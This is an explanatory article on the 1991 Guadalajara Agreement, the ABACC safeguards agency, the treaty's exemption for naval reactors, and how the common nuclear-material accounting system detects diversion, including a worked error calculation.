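# The 1991 Guadalajara Agreement and the founding design of ABACC

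## Why Brazil and Argentina wrote an agreement of their own

The Guadalajara Agreement is a treaty that commits Brazil and Argentina to using nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. Presidents Fernando Collor de Mello of Brazil and Carlos Menem of Argentina signed it on 18 July 1991 in Guadalajara, Mexico, during the first summit of Latin American and Iberian leaders. The two governments renounced nuclear explosives and placed all their nuclear material under one accounting system, the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (SCCC). They created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system. Its inspectors from each country check the other country's plants. ABACC remains the world's only two-country nuclear safeguards agency, as Dunlap notes in *ABACC to the future* (2022).

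Most states that wanted to prove their nuclear work was peaceful joined the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Brazil and Argentina had refused to join for more than twenty years, and their reasons largely explain what they wrote instead.

### The technology and the two treaties

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share to between three and five per cent for most power reactors and to around ninety per cent for a bomb. The same machines can do both if the operator puts the uranium through more stages for a bomb. Most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is already done by the time the uranium is good enough for a reactor. Reprocessing is another route to weapons material. Some of the uranium in a running reactor turns into plutonium, and chemists can dissolve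 the used fuel and separate out the plutonium to make either fresh fuel or a weapon. Outsiders can therefore infer little about a government's intentions from the mere fact that its country has an enrichment plant.

Safeguards are the usual answer to that problem. Plant operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors count, measure and compare to detect diversion, the removal of declared material from peaceful use to make an explosive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out inspections worldwide, but only as far as each state has agreed. Some states accept inspectors only for the plants and materials they buy abroad. Others accept "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in the country, including material it produces itself.

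The NPT divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had set off a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so they could keep their weapons while promising to negotiate towards disarmament. Everyone else who joined had to give up nuclear explosives and accept full-scope IAEA safeguards. The ban included explosives for peaceful uses such as digging canals or opening mines, which engineers in the 1960s took seriously. Only the five weapon states could supply such explosions, as a service to the other members.

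The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments opened for signature in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from the region. Brazil and Argentina preferred it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because they had helped to write it. The Argentine diplomat and historian Rodrigo Mallea writes in *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña* that their delegations coordinated closely and won an article on peaceful nuclear explosions despite American, British and Soviet opposition. He interprets this as a position of principle that any country could develop a technology for peaceful use if the great powers could.

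Both countries signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967, but it did not fully apply to either until 1994. Brazil had ratified it but had not waived Article 28, which kept the treaty out of force for a state until every eligible country had joined. Dunlap writes that neither country ratified the treaty and blames a quarrel over dams, which oversimplifies Brazil's position. Mallea points to substantive objections over the reach of the safeguards and outside powers' failure to commit to the treaty's protocols.

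Brazil and Argentina did not sign the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. It fixed in law the division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them, and did little to make the first group disarm.

### Two programmes outside inspection

That refusal had few consequences in 1968, but it began to cause problems after May 1974, when India, also outside the NPT, exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful and had built with help from foreign suppliers. The suppliers tightened their terms. Canada reopened its contracts for Argentina's second power station, Mallea writes, and the United States put heavy pressure on West Germany over a 1975 deal to sell Brazil the whole fuel cycle. A 1978 US law then required full-scope safeguards from every buyer, which put at risk the supply of enriched uranium for Argentine research reactors and Brazilian power plants.

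The pressure was meant to get Brazil and Argentina to join the NPT. Instead, in the late 1970s, each secretly decided to develop its own enrichment and reprocessing.

The two countries had started from different technologies. Brazil had chosen light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium, while Argentina's power reactors ran on natural uranium and used heavy water. In November 1983, weeks before it handed power to an elected president, Argentina's military junta announced that it had mastered uranium enrichment at Pilcaniyeu, a little-known site in Patagonia. Argentine scientists were also working on reprocessing at Ezeiza, outside Buenos Aires.

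Brazil's German reactors came under strict safeguards, and the armed forces concluded that the reactors would never bring nuclear independence. Each service therefore pursued its own project. The air force tried enriching uranium with lasers, the army planned a graphite reactor well suited to making plutonium, and the navy built centrifuges, officially to fuel a nuclear-powered submarine. Only the navy made much progress. Its pilot plant was at Aramar, in Iperó, São Paulo state.

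None of this broke a treaty that either country had in force, but it left both countries with a dilemma. Signing the NPT would have meant dropping a position their diplomats had defended in public for years, and staying out meant losing access to a market their programmes needed. The United States even blocked the sale of fast computers to Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company.

### From the generals' agreement to a common system

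Brazil and Argentina shared this problem, but they could not act on it together while they were in dispute over the Paraná River, where Brazil and Paraguay were building the huge Itaipú dam upstream of Argentina. The three countries settled the dispute in October 1979, and on 17 May 1980 the military presidents Jorge Videla of Argentina and João Figueiredo of Brazil signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation in Buenos Aires.

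It had some practical content. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge's *Argentina and Brazil* describes an exchange of Argentine zirconium for Brazilian uranium and a contract for a Brazilian state firm to build parts of the pressure vessel for Argentina's third power reactor. The two governments also agreed to coordinate their positions in international forums. But neither opened its secret plants or promised to forgo nuclear weapons.

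Civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, a dossier built on papers from both foreign ministries, begins with an Argentine memorandum of May 1985, whose drafters wanted the two countries to inspect each other and renounce peaceful nuclear explosions. President Raúl Alfonsín proposed mutual inspections to Brazil's president, José Sarney, at Foz do Iguaçu that November. Brazilian officials had prepared to resist the idea, and Sarney's government offered a joint working group instead.

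The working group, made up of diplomats and people from both countries' nuclear energy commissions, turned out to matter a good deal. Under the Iperó declaration of April 1988, it became a permanent committee that met every 120 days, alternating between the two countries. Sara Kutchesfahani, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, credits these experts with designing the inspection system that the presidents later adopted.

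Meanwhile the presidents showed each other their most sensitive sites. Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. That September, he sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín privately that Brazil too could enrich uranium, before announcing it publicly. Alfonsín went to Aramar in April 1988, and a joint visit to the Ezeiza reprocessing laboratories followed in November. Each visit produced a declaration, but none of the declarations required either country to admit inspectors.

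Then voters removed both governing parties from office, and observers wondered whether any of this would last. Collor went further than Sarney had. In September 1990 he sealed a shaft at Serra do Cachimbo, an air force site in the Amazon where, according to a 1986 report in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, the military had prepared for a nuclear test. He then told the United Nations that Brazil renounced peaceful nuclear explosions.

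On 28 November 1990 he and Menem met at Foz do Iguaçu and signed a declaration on common nuclear policy. (One Brazilian press note puts it on 20 November; the signed text and the IAEA's *Argentine-Brazilian Declaration of Common Nuclear Policy* (1990) both have the 28th.) They approved the SCCC, which the permanent committee had already worked out, for all nuclear activities in both countries. They also gave their officials 45 days to do four things:

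- exchange lists describing every nuclear facility;
- exchange declarations of their opening stocks of nuclear material;
- carry out the first reciprocal inspections, limited to the central record systems;
- present the system of records and reports to the IAEA, so that it would fit with what both countries already filed there.

The two countries would then negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on the SCCC, and afterwards take the steps needed to bring Tlatelolco fully into force. In *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*, Burns (1990) sent US nuclear regulators an English translation that gets this order wrong. In it, the two presidents undertake to act on Tlatelolco "pending" the IAEA agreement, as if they meant to do so while they waited. In the Spanish original, they undertake to act once that agreement is concluded. The plan does not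 mention the NPT.

### Was there an arms race to end?

People who agree on the dates above still disagree about what the treaty ended. Officials often say it averted a potential arms race. At the thirtieth anniversary, the official wording, quoted in MercoPress's *Argentina and Brazil commemorate when they agreed...* (2021), was that the two countries "gave up the development, production and acquisition and use of nuclear arms". The phrase is ambiguous, because a state can give up a right it never used. MercoPress's *Argentina and Brazil celebrate 25th anniversary of accord which buried nuclear rivalry* (2016) more bluntly repeated the claim that the military regimes had planned nuclear weapons.

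Real evidence supports this view, most of it Brazilian. In August 1981 the staff of Brazil's National Security Council warned in a secret study that Argentina could make a nuclear device sooner than Brazil could. In November 1984 the council's secretary, General Venturini, signed a document that listed the production of nuclear explosives among the aims of the military programme, though for "peaceful purposes". The suspicion continued after the military governments ended. In 1985 the Brazilian press reported that the army minister favoured building a bomb, and the Argentine ambassador asked for an urgent explanation. On 10 October 1985, according to an Argentine report in the Wilson Center dossier, a Brazilian military aircraft left its route to Chile and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice.

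Mallea takes the other side, arguing that the rivalry was about prestige and rivers and was never bitter enough to warrant bombs. In Mallea's account, it did not extend to the nuclear field, where a shared dislike of the NPT brought the two countries together. Well before 1980, they had a gentlemen's agreement to take turns in a seat on the IAEA's board. Their nuclear commissions exchanged visits in 1967 and 1968, and by 1968, when both countries had military governments, a draft cooperation agreement was circulating in Buenos Aires. Brazil's last military government proposed a joint renunciation of peaceful nuclear explosions in 1984. A commission that Alfonsín appointed found that Argentina's nuclear agency had not set out to make weapons. Brazil's own intelligence agents in Buenos Aires had reached much the same conclusion in 1982.

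The claim that rivalry stayed out of the nuclear field seems too strong. It is hard to reconcile with the overflight or the 1981 study, and other historians who stress the early cooperation do not go so far. Kutchesfahani traces the rapprochement to the late 1960s, but her Nuclear Engineering International article also calls those years a time of intense rivalry, "particularly in the nuclear sphere". Dunlap's doctoral dissertation finds that the drive to complete the fuel cycle sharpened the competition up to the mid-1980s. The cooperation that the generals allowed covered the open parts of the two programmes. The enrichment plants, which were the main worry, stayed closed to the other country until 1987.

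Still, the record supports a race for capability between two governments that could not prove their intentions to each other, rather than an arms race. In decades of access to once-secret files, researchers have found a Brazilian plan for an explosive and considerable evidence that the two countries watched each other, but no sign that either was assembling a weapon. The civilian inquiries are weaker evidence than they look, at least for Brazil, where Sarney's review commission did not examine the military programme. The treaty turned promises that a later president could have dropped into a legal obligation, with inspectors. It did not halt a bomb programme, since Collor had closed the shaft and renounced peaceful explosions ten months before Guadalajara.

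### Signature and entry into force

A treaty of their own appealed to Collor and Menem because they could offer the same assurances that the NPT required without signing it. Mallea writes that both governments still thought signing the NPT would be too abrupt a change in policy. Collor hoped the United States would lift its export blocks, and Argentina wanted to keep selling research reactors abroad.

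The treaty's preamble, in the Portuguese text published by FUNAG, the Brazilian foreign ministry's foundation, cites the whole sequence from the 1980 agreement to the 1990 declaration. Under Article XX, the treaty would take effect on the day the two governments exchanged their ratifications. Both congresses approved it within months, despite friction in Brazil between Collor and the military high command over the safeguards, and it entered into force in December 1991. On 13 December the two countries and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement, their joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The preamble to that agreement, in ABACC's published copy, already describes Brazil and Argentina as parties to the Guadalajara treaty. The United Nations later printed the treaty in its official series as *No. 28627. Brazil and Argentina* (2000).

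The rest of the 1990 plan followed in the order the presidents had set. The Quadripartite Agreement came into force in March 1994, and Tlatelolco applied fully to both countries by the end of May. They then went beyond the plan and joined the NPT after all, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Mallea argues that by then they had already imposed on themselves every non-proliferation obligation the treaty contained.

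## What "exclusively peaceful use" permits and forbids

Mallea is nearly right that Brazil and Argentina had already taken on every obligation in the NPT. Those obligations are in the first four articles of the Guadalajara Agreement (FUNAG, *Acordo entre a República Federativa do Brasil e a República Argentina*), which go further than the NPT on some points and fall short of it on one.

### The promise

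Under Article I, each government must use the nuclear material and plants it controls only for peaceful purposes. It must not take part in testing, using, making or acquiring a nuclear weapon. It also must not receive, store, install or possess one in any form, so it cannot host another country's weapons. Each government must prohibit and prevent these acts on its own territory, whoever commits them, and must not encourage, authorise or join in them anywhere else.

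Argentina and Brazil took the wording of the weapons bans almost unchanged from Article 1 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco. That wording is stricter than the NPT on hosting another country's nuclear weapons. The NPT forbids a non-nuclear state to take control of a nuclear weapon, but Germany and Italy, both NPT members, host American bombs that remain under American control.

The duty of peaceful use is vaguer, because the treaty does not define "peaceful". It is also broader than the SCCC, which checks only for diversion to explosives. For example, an army could make tank armour from depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, cites this as a military but non-nuclear use in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017). It would arguably break the promise in Article I, but it would raise no objection under the SCCC, because material leaves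 that system once it goes to a non-nuclear use.

Article II protects each country's right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and to keep its industrial, technological and commercial secrets. No article caps enrichment or bans reprocessing. Either country may enrich uranium to weapons grade or separate plutonium if the purpose is peaceful and the material goes into the common accounts. This was deliberate. In a press note issued with the treaty, Brazil's government listed preserving both countries' technological gains among the basic premises of the SCCC. A country could therefore comply with the treaty and still hold most of what a bomb requires, so the treaty depends heavily on the accounts.

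Article IV therefore places all nuclear material in all nuclear activities under the SCCC, whether on either country's territory or anywhere else under its control. The IAEA's standard agreement covers only "peaceful" nuclear activities. Rockwood writes that Brazil and Argentina asked the IAEA to leave that word out of the matching article of the Quadripartite Agreement because they had already promised each other that all their nuclear activities would be peaceful.

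### Peaceful nuclear explosives

Under Article I(3), neither country may test, use, make or acquire any nuclear explosive device, even for a peaceful purpose such as digging a canal. The ban exists because there is at present no technical way to tell a peaceful device from a weapon, and it lasts only as long as that remains true.

It is hard to imagine what would meet the condition, because a device that can move a hillside can also destroy a town, depending on where it is placed. But the condition let both governments give way without conceding an old argument about the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

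Article 18 of that treaty lets members carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, even with devices similar to those in weapons, as long as they respect the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons. Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that releases nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way and has characteristics suited to war. Brazil and Argentina read Article 18 as allowing them to build and use their own nuclear explosives. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union replied that every existing nuclear explosive has characteristics suited to war, so Article 18 would not permit any peaceful explosions until someone invented a device without those characteristics.

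In 1991 Brazil and Argentina accepted the technical part of that reply but kept their own reading of the law. In a background note that FUNAG prints after the treaty, Brazil's government described the new promise as fully compatible with Tlatelolco but wider, because it also renounced all nuclear explosives. The promise is wider only if Tlatelolco allowed peaceful nuclear explosives, which was Brazil's old position.

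The NPT contains no such condition. Its safeguards article, in the copy published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" together. Mallea's claim is therefore slightly wrong, because when the two countries joined the NPT, they accepted a ban that no advance in engineering could lift. In 1998 both also ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids every nuclear explosion but has still not entered into force. The condition remains in the Guadalajara text but has almost no effect. If an engineer invented a nuclear explosive that could be used for excavation but not as a weapon, the Guadalajara ban would lapse, but the NPT's would still apply.

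### Submarine reactors

Under Article III, nothing in the treaty limits either country's right to use nuclear energy to propel or operate any type of vehicle, "including submarines", because the treaty counts both propulsion and operation as peaceful uses. This applies even to submarines armed with torpedoes, so "peaceful", read alongside Article I, means something close to "not explosive".

This mattered most to Brazil, whose navy has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since 1979 (Böhlke 2022, *O sistema de salvaguardas da Agência Internacional de Energia Atômica*). A diesel-electric submarine has to come up regularly for air, but a reactor needs none, so a nuclear submarine can stay hidden underwater for as long as its food and the crew's endurance last.

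Under Article IV of the treaty's Annex, ABACC's inspections stop while a country is using nuclear material to propel or run a vehicle. ABACC also loses access to the accounting and operating records, and the country stops sending notifications and reports. ABACC still registers the total quantity and composition of the material and any transfer out of the country's control, and the normal procedures resume when the material leaves that use. The article extends the same treatment to unspecified "other activities" that by their nature need a special procedure. It does not require ABACC's consent to the suspension.

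Critics worry that a government could assign uranium to its submarine programme, wait for the inspectors to leave and put some of it into a weapon. The danger is greater if the reactor runs on highly enriched uranium, as some navies' reactors do. Submarines also operate out of inspectors' reach, as the International Business Times noted when Brazil opened talks on the subject. The IAEA's standard agreement has a similar exemption, and Rockwood warns that careless use of it could "greatly increase the potential for undetected diversion". An article in InDepthNews adds that exempting naval fuel would create a two-tier system of inspection, which is an awkward charge for Brazil given its old complaint about the NPT.

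Böhlke also reports, without sharing it, a worry about precedent. No country has yet used the exemption. Any non-nuclear state that asks for it attracts suspicion, which serves as an early warning. Once Brazil has gone through the process, later applicants may face less scrutiny, including any that want a bomb.

Silva (2023) replies that there is no gap, because the IAEA's agreements already provide for naval fuel and lack only the detailed procedures. This seems legally correct. Rockwood likewise writes that Brazil cannot remove material or plants from IAEA oversight merely by linking them to the submarine. It has to declare them and then negotiate any limits on access.

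But the critics' worry is mainly practical. ABACC's register shows how much uranium went into naval use, and the agency can compare that figure with the amount that comes out, perhaps years later and after the reactor has burned part of the fuel. The Annex alone does not provide for any checks in between. Whether this gap exists in practice depends on procedures that Silva concedes do not yet exist.

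### What the IAEA requires

The Annex governs only ABACC's checks. The IAEA's rule, Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, requires more. Brazil must tell the IAEA, through ABACC, what it plans to do. It must also declare that the plan breaks no earlier undertaking to the IAEA and that the material will not be used in explosives. Brazil and the IAEA must then agree on an arrangement identifying, as far as possible, when the special procedures apply. Throughout, the IAEA must be kept informed of the material's total quantity and composition and of any exports. Article 13 also names prototypes, meaning test reactors on land, which the Annex does not mention. Any other activity qualifies for the special procedures only if the IAEA agrees.

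Most non-nuclear members of the NPT have a different clause, modelled on paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard text. Its heading refers to the "non-application of safeguards" to material in "non-peaceful activities". Brazil and Argentina had promised safeguards on everything and declared propulsion peaceful, so they could accept neither phrase, and Article 13 is headed "Special procedures". Böhlke stresses this change, insisting that safeguards continue in another form. The change of name probably matters less than Böhlke suggests. Rockwood treats several of the differences as not substantive, and the Guadalajara Annex itself uses the word "suspension" for ABACC's inspections.

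Böhlke and Rockwood agree on one real difference, which favours Brazil. An arrangement under Article 13 may deal only with such matters as timing, procedure and reporting, whereas paragraph 14 adds "etc." to the list. Under either clause, the IAEA gets no classified knowledge of the activity and no say in whether it goes ahead.

That leaves room for dispute only over when the exemption starts. The diplomats who negotiated the standard text around 1970 agreed, but did not write into it, that enrichment, reprocessing, transport and storage are not intrinsically military and should stay under ordinary inspection. Canada raised the question in the late 1980s, when it was planning nuclear submarines. One of its options was to take uranium out of safeguards before shipping it abroad for enrichment. The IAEA's staff wanted the exemption to start as late as possible, Rockwood writes, and Canada dropped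 the plan before the two sides reached an arrangement.

Böhlke expects much the same dispute with Brazil. The navy might want the special procedures to begin at enrichment, to hide the exact enrichment level, or at fuel fabrication, to hide the fuel's design. The IAEA might ask to verify the loading of the reactor at the naval base in Itaguaí and to put seals on its refuelling hatch. Böhlke thinks the navy would probably refuse to let inspectors inside the submarine. The two sides may also disagree about the end of the reactor's life, when the IAEA would like to watch the used fuel being removed and the navy would rather show it once it is in the storage pool.

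The navy's case for hiding the enrichment level looks weak. Both the Annex and Article 13 require Brazil to disclose the material's composition, and the most important part of that for uranium fuel is the enrichment level.

### The talks on Brazil's submarine

Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to start negotiating, and it sent a proposal in May 2022. Later that year the agency's staff visited the plants involved and presented their own concept. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the agency, ABACC and Brazil held four more meetings between May 2023 and November 2024, partly on how to protect secrets at the prototype reactor. In September 2024 they tested a procedure at the reactor that lets inspectors check the building against its declared design while shielding sensitive information. Brazil has said that it will make the fuel in plants already under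 IAEA and ABACC safeguards.

Neither the Quadripartite Agreement nor the standard text specifies who at the IAEA approves a finished arrangement. Böhlke argues that the staff could, as they already approve the technical documents attached to safeguards agreements, but wonders whether any director general would take the responsibility. The present one apparently will not, since the IAEA report commits the director general to sending the arrangement to the Board of Governors, where member states sit, "for appropriate action". Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear submarines with American and British help, supported this in *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a statement to the Board, and opposed any parallel process among member states that might weaken the staff's independence.

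In November 2025 Japan's representative told the IAEA Board of Governors that Brazil and the IAEA had "accelerated" their technical discussions (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). They do not seem to have concluded an arrangement in 2026. Böhlke gave 2029 as the planned launch date for the submarine, but *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that it is now due 13 years late and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. The land-based prototype should need fuel sooner, and Article 13 also applies to it.

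### How firmly the promise binds

The Guadalajara Agreement has no end date. Brazil and Argentina can amend it whenever they both wish. Under Article XXI, however, an amendment takes effect only when they exchange ratifications, as they did for the original agreement, so their presidents cannot loosen the peaceful-use commitment through a joint declaration alone.

Under Article XXII, either country can leave the agreement by sending the other a diplomatic note and informing the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the note arrives, and the departing country does not have to give a reason. The NPT requires only three months' notice, but a departing member must notify every other member and the UN Security Council, and explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The drafters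 of the Guadalajara Agreement may have thought a neighbour would not need the reasons explained.

Brazilian politicians still occasionally raise the idea of acquiring nuclear weapons. In September 2025 the mines and energy minister, Alexandre Silveira, said that Brazil might one day need them to guarantee its defence, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons* (2025). He was describing a long-term debate, not a change of policy. To acquire them lawfully, Brazil would have to amend its constitution, which allows only peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and withdraw from the NPT, the Treaty of Tlatelolco and the Guadalajara Agreement. If it gave notice under all three on the same day, the first two would stop binding it after three months and the Guadalajara Agreement after six.

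## How the common accounting system detects missing material

The treaty allows Brazil and Argentina to enrich uranium and separate plutonium, so each needs a way to know that the other has not used the material in a bomb. Article V therefore sets up the common accounting system (SCCC), and an Annex contains its basic rules. In the text that FUNAG published, the system's aim is to verify "with a reasonable degree of certainty" that neither country is diverting nuclear material.

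A plant that handles tonnes of uranium as powder, pellets or gas almost never finds exactly the amount listed in its records, because some uranium sticks to pipes and filters and every scale is slightly inaccurate. Inspectors have to distinguish these ordinary discrepancies from a diversion, and they cannot do so with full certainty.

### What goes into the accounts

Under Article II of the Annex, control begins when a plant produces material pure enough to go straight into fuel fabrication or enrichment, or when either country imports material at that stage or a later one. The accounts therefore exclude uranium ore and the crude concentrate that mills extract from it. They cover the purified material and everything derived from it, including the plutonium that forms in a reactor.

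Under Article III of the Annex, material leaves the accounts when it passes out of both countries' control, or when it goes to a non-nuclear use or a nuclear use that is not relevant to the SCCC. It also leaves once a process has consumed, diluted or changed it so much that it has no relevant nuclear use or cannot practically be recovered. *Os instrumentos jurídicos de salvaguardas nucleares instituídos pelo acordo para o uso* (Bins, 2010) explains that the operator must ask for the material's release rather than simply write it off. Submarine fuel stays on ABACC's register under separate rules.

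The basic unit of the system is the material balance area, a plant or part of a plant for which the operator records all nuclear material that enters, leaves or remains. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* covers accounting for these areas, whole facilities and states. Inspectors can trace a loss more easily when the records place it in one workshop rather than somewhere in the country.

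When one area sends uranium to another, both measure it, and the Annex calls for procedures to review any difference between the shipper's figure and the receiver's. A difference may mean one scale needs calibrating or someone removed material on the way. The operator also takes a physical inventory from time to time, listing and measuring all the material on hand, and compares the total with the accounting records.

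According to *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024), ABACC's inspectors audit the accounting records and check the material itself. They count and identify items, weigh some of them, test them with radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. They follow a sampling plan rather than measuring everything. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 579 accounting reports from the two countries, 95 audits, 48 checks of physical inventories and 1,581 measurements with portable instruments.

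Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. If a seal is intact, inspectors can rely on their last measurement of the material behind it. ABACC applied 1,265 seals in 2024 and owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. Equipment at four nuclear power stations also sends data on its own condition to ABACC's headquarters, so that staff can repair a fault before they lose track of the material.

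This is especially useful for used reactor fuel, which is too radioactive to handle and hard to measure again once in storage. Between April and September 2024, Brazil moved used fuel from its Angra 2 power station into dry storage, and ABACC kept inspectors there almost continuously. Inspectors' working time, including travel and preparation, rose to 1,222 days, largely because of that operation. ABACC's secretary, Marco Marzo, had told the IAEA's General Conference that the figure for 2023 was 874.

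### When a difference means something

The central calculation for each area is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A hypothetical fuel factory starts the year with 2,000 kg of uranium, receives 10,000 kg and ships 9,500 kg. According to its books, 2,500 kg should be left, but the physical inventory is 2,488 kg.

2,000 + 10,000 − 9,500 − 2,488 = 12 kg

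How much the missing 12 kg matters depends first on its enrichment. The IAEA judges losses against a "significant quantity", its estimate of the amount of a material that could be enough for one explosive device. For enriched uranium, it counts only the uranium-235. Bins, citing a 1994 work by José Pontes Moreira, gives the significant quantities as 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, 25 kg in highly enriched uranium, and 8 kg of plutonium. The line between low and high enrichment is 20 per cent. At 4 per cent enrichment, the missing 12 kg contains 0.48 kg of uranium-235, less than a hundredth of a significant quantity. At 90 per cent, it would contain 10.8 kg, more than two-fifths of one.

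Whether a difference suggests missing material also depends on how precisely the factory measures. Suppose each of the four figures has a standard error of 0.1 per cent, and the errors are independent. The standard errors are then 2 kg for the opening stock, 10 kg for receipts, 9.5 kg for shipments and about 2.5 kg for the closing stock. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, here about 14 kg. The 12 kg difference is smaller than that, so it is no evidence that material is missing. If the factory measured five times as precisely, the combined error would be just under 3 kg, and a 12 kg difference would need an explanation.

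If inspectors queried any difference larger than about 28 kg in either direction, which is twice the combined error, they would do so about one year in twenty even when no material was missing. They would miss a real loss of 28 kg about half the time.

| | Uranium at 4% | Uranium at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in the missing 12 kg | 0.48 kg | 10.8 kg |
| Significant quantity of uranium-235 | 75 kg | 25 kg |
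| Uranium-235 in a 28 kg loss | 1.1 kg | 25.2 kg |

At 4 per cent, the accounts would show a loss long before it reached a significant quantity. At 90 per cent, the same accounts could miss enough for a bomb. (A factory handling ten tonnes of bomb-grade uranium a year is far-fetched, but smaller plants with poorer measurements have the same problem.)

A difference of zero would not rule out missing uranium either, because an operator who removed some could also record false weights. Inspectors therefore take their own measurements.

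Bins cites two objections from a 2006 pamphlet by the Australian Conservation Foundation. The first is that accounting at a large reprocessing plant cannot reliably detect losses of tens of kilograms, and that finding them takes weeks or months. This is a serious weakness, and it is the same problem shown in the 90 per cent column, here for plutonium. It matters less for Brazil and Argentina, since ABACC's 2024 table of 75 facilities has no category for reprocessing plants. The second objection is that the significant quantities are too high, because 4 kg of suitable plutonium would make a weapon. If so, a loss well below the official figure can be dangerous.

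ABACC does not have to use the IAEA's thresholds. In the 1990s paper *Regional Safeguards Arrangements*, Marzo, Lee Gonzales and colleagues say there is "no basic constraint" on how ABACC defines significant quantities or detection times. In practice, ABACC still counts in significant quantities and gives a total of 4,780 for the two countries in 2025. A significant quantity is a unit of account, so this total does not mean that they could build 4,780 bombs. On the IAEA's scale, ten tonnes of natural uranium count as one significant quantity.

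### How closely ABACC watches each plant

Article V of the Annex bases the level of control at a plant on the plant's "strategic value", which depends on six factors.

The two columns of the table differ in the category of material, including its isotopic composition. Conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into part of a weapon. It is longer for uranium at 4 per cent than for uranium at 90 per cent, because the former would need further enrichment first. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) gave one month as its goal for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. A yearly stocktaking is adequate for the factory's 4 per cent uranium but would be much too slow to meet that goal.

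The size of a plant's inventory and the flow of material through it affect how large the error can be. Nearly all of the factory's 14 kg error comes from the uranium moving in and out. If the inventory and flow were both a tenth as large, the error would be too.

The category of plant matters because a fuel factory changes the form of uranium but not its enrichment, whereas operators of a centrifuge plant could enrich uranium further than they had declared by putting it through more stages. The Annex also compares each plant's importance with that of other existing plants, but gives no method for doing so. It also takes into account whether containment and surveillance methods are available. If a fuel factory kept half its stock in a sealed store under a camera, inspectors would have less to remeasure at each visit.

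Marzo and colleagues describe how this worked at two facilities. At CONUAR, which makes reactor fuel in Argentina, ABACC normally checked the physical inventory once a year and made three other inspections, using 21 inspector-days. Brazil's enrichment laboratory at Aramar was small, but it received one inventory check, five other scheduled inspections and three unannounced ones, using about 30 inspector-days. Much of the extra work went into confirming that the laboratory was operating as declared, which inspectors cannot establish from a material balance alone.

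### The fixed rules and the working rules

The treaty contains none of these inspection schedules. Its Annex is only a few pages long, and Gonzalez and colleagues call it "a kind of stone clause" because changing it means amending the treaty. The working detail is in the General Procedures of the SCCC, which the Secretariat negotiates with the two governments and the Commission approves. The procedures can be updated without a new treaty.

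The General Procedures cover operators' records, measurement systems, notices of transfers and the scope of inspections. According to ABACC, they also contain safeguards requirements for licensing a plant and procedures for each country's nuclear authority. Gonzalez and colleagues think these provisions go beyond what the IAEA's system requires.

Application Manuals provide the plant-level detail. The Annex provides for manuals by category of plant, but Gonzalez and colleagues describe a separate manual for each facility, so practice seems to have become more specific than the treaty text. Each operator also completes a Technical Questionnaire describing the plant's design, which inspectors later check against the building.

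The first version of the SCCC, from 1990, was designed to fit INFCIRC/66, an older IAEA system for states that accepted safeguards only on particular plants and materials. After the two governments decided to accept IAEA safeguards on everything, their experts prepared a second version to fit INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard agreement.

The Annex follows that model closely. Full control starts at the same point and ends under much the same rules. Most of the accounting measures also match, including records for each material balance area and reviews of shipper-receiver differences.

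The stated aims differ more. The aim of INFCIRC/153, as Bins quotes it, is "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" to explosives or "for purposes unknown". The Annex sets no deadline or quantity, and it mentions only explosives. Read literally, it could require ABACC to show where missing uranium had gone. The difference probably matters little, since the treaty requires the Secretariat to report every discrepancy it finds in the records, whatever the cause. Unlike the Annex, INFCIRC/153 also limits the amount of routine inspection.

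There is no sign of a third version of the General Procedures. Gonzalez and colleagues called the second "definitive" in 2024. ABACC's timeline of its history, which runs to 2024, lists no revision, and neither do the news items on its home page in November 2026. The Commission could have approved small changes without announcing them.

Inspection methods have since changed considerably. ABACC and the IAEA now inspect conversion and fuel plants at random and at short notice, which leaves operators less time to hide a discrepancy. ABACC's *Our Work* also describes software the agency wrote for joint audits with the IAEA. In 2024 ABACC's inspectors first used alumina pellets to sample uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas. The pellets take up the gas, so inspectors no longer have to collect it in gaseous form.

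### Plants that nobody has declared

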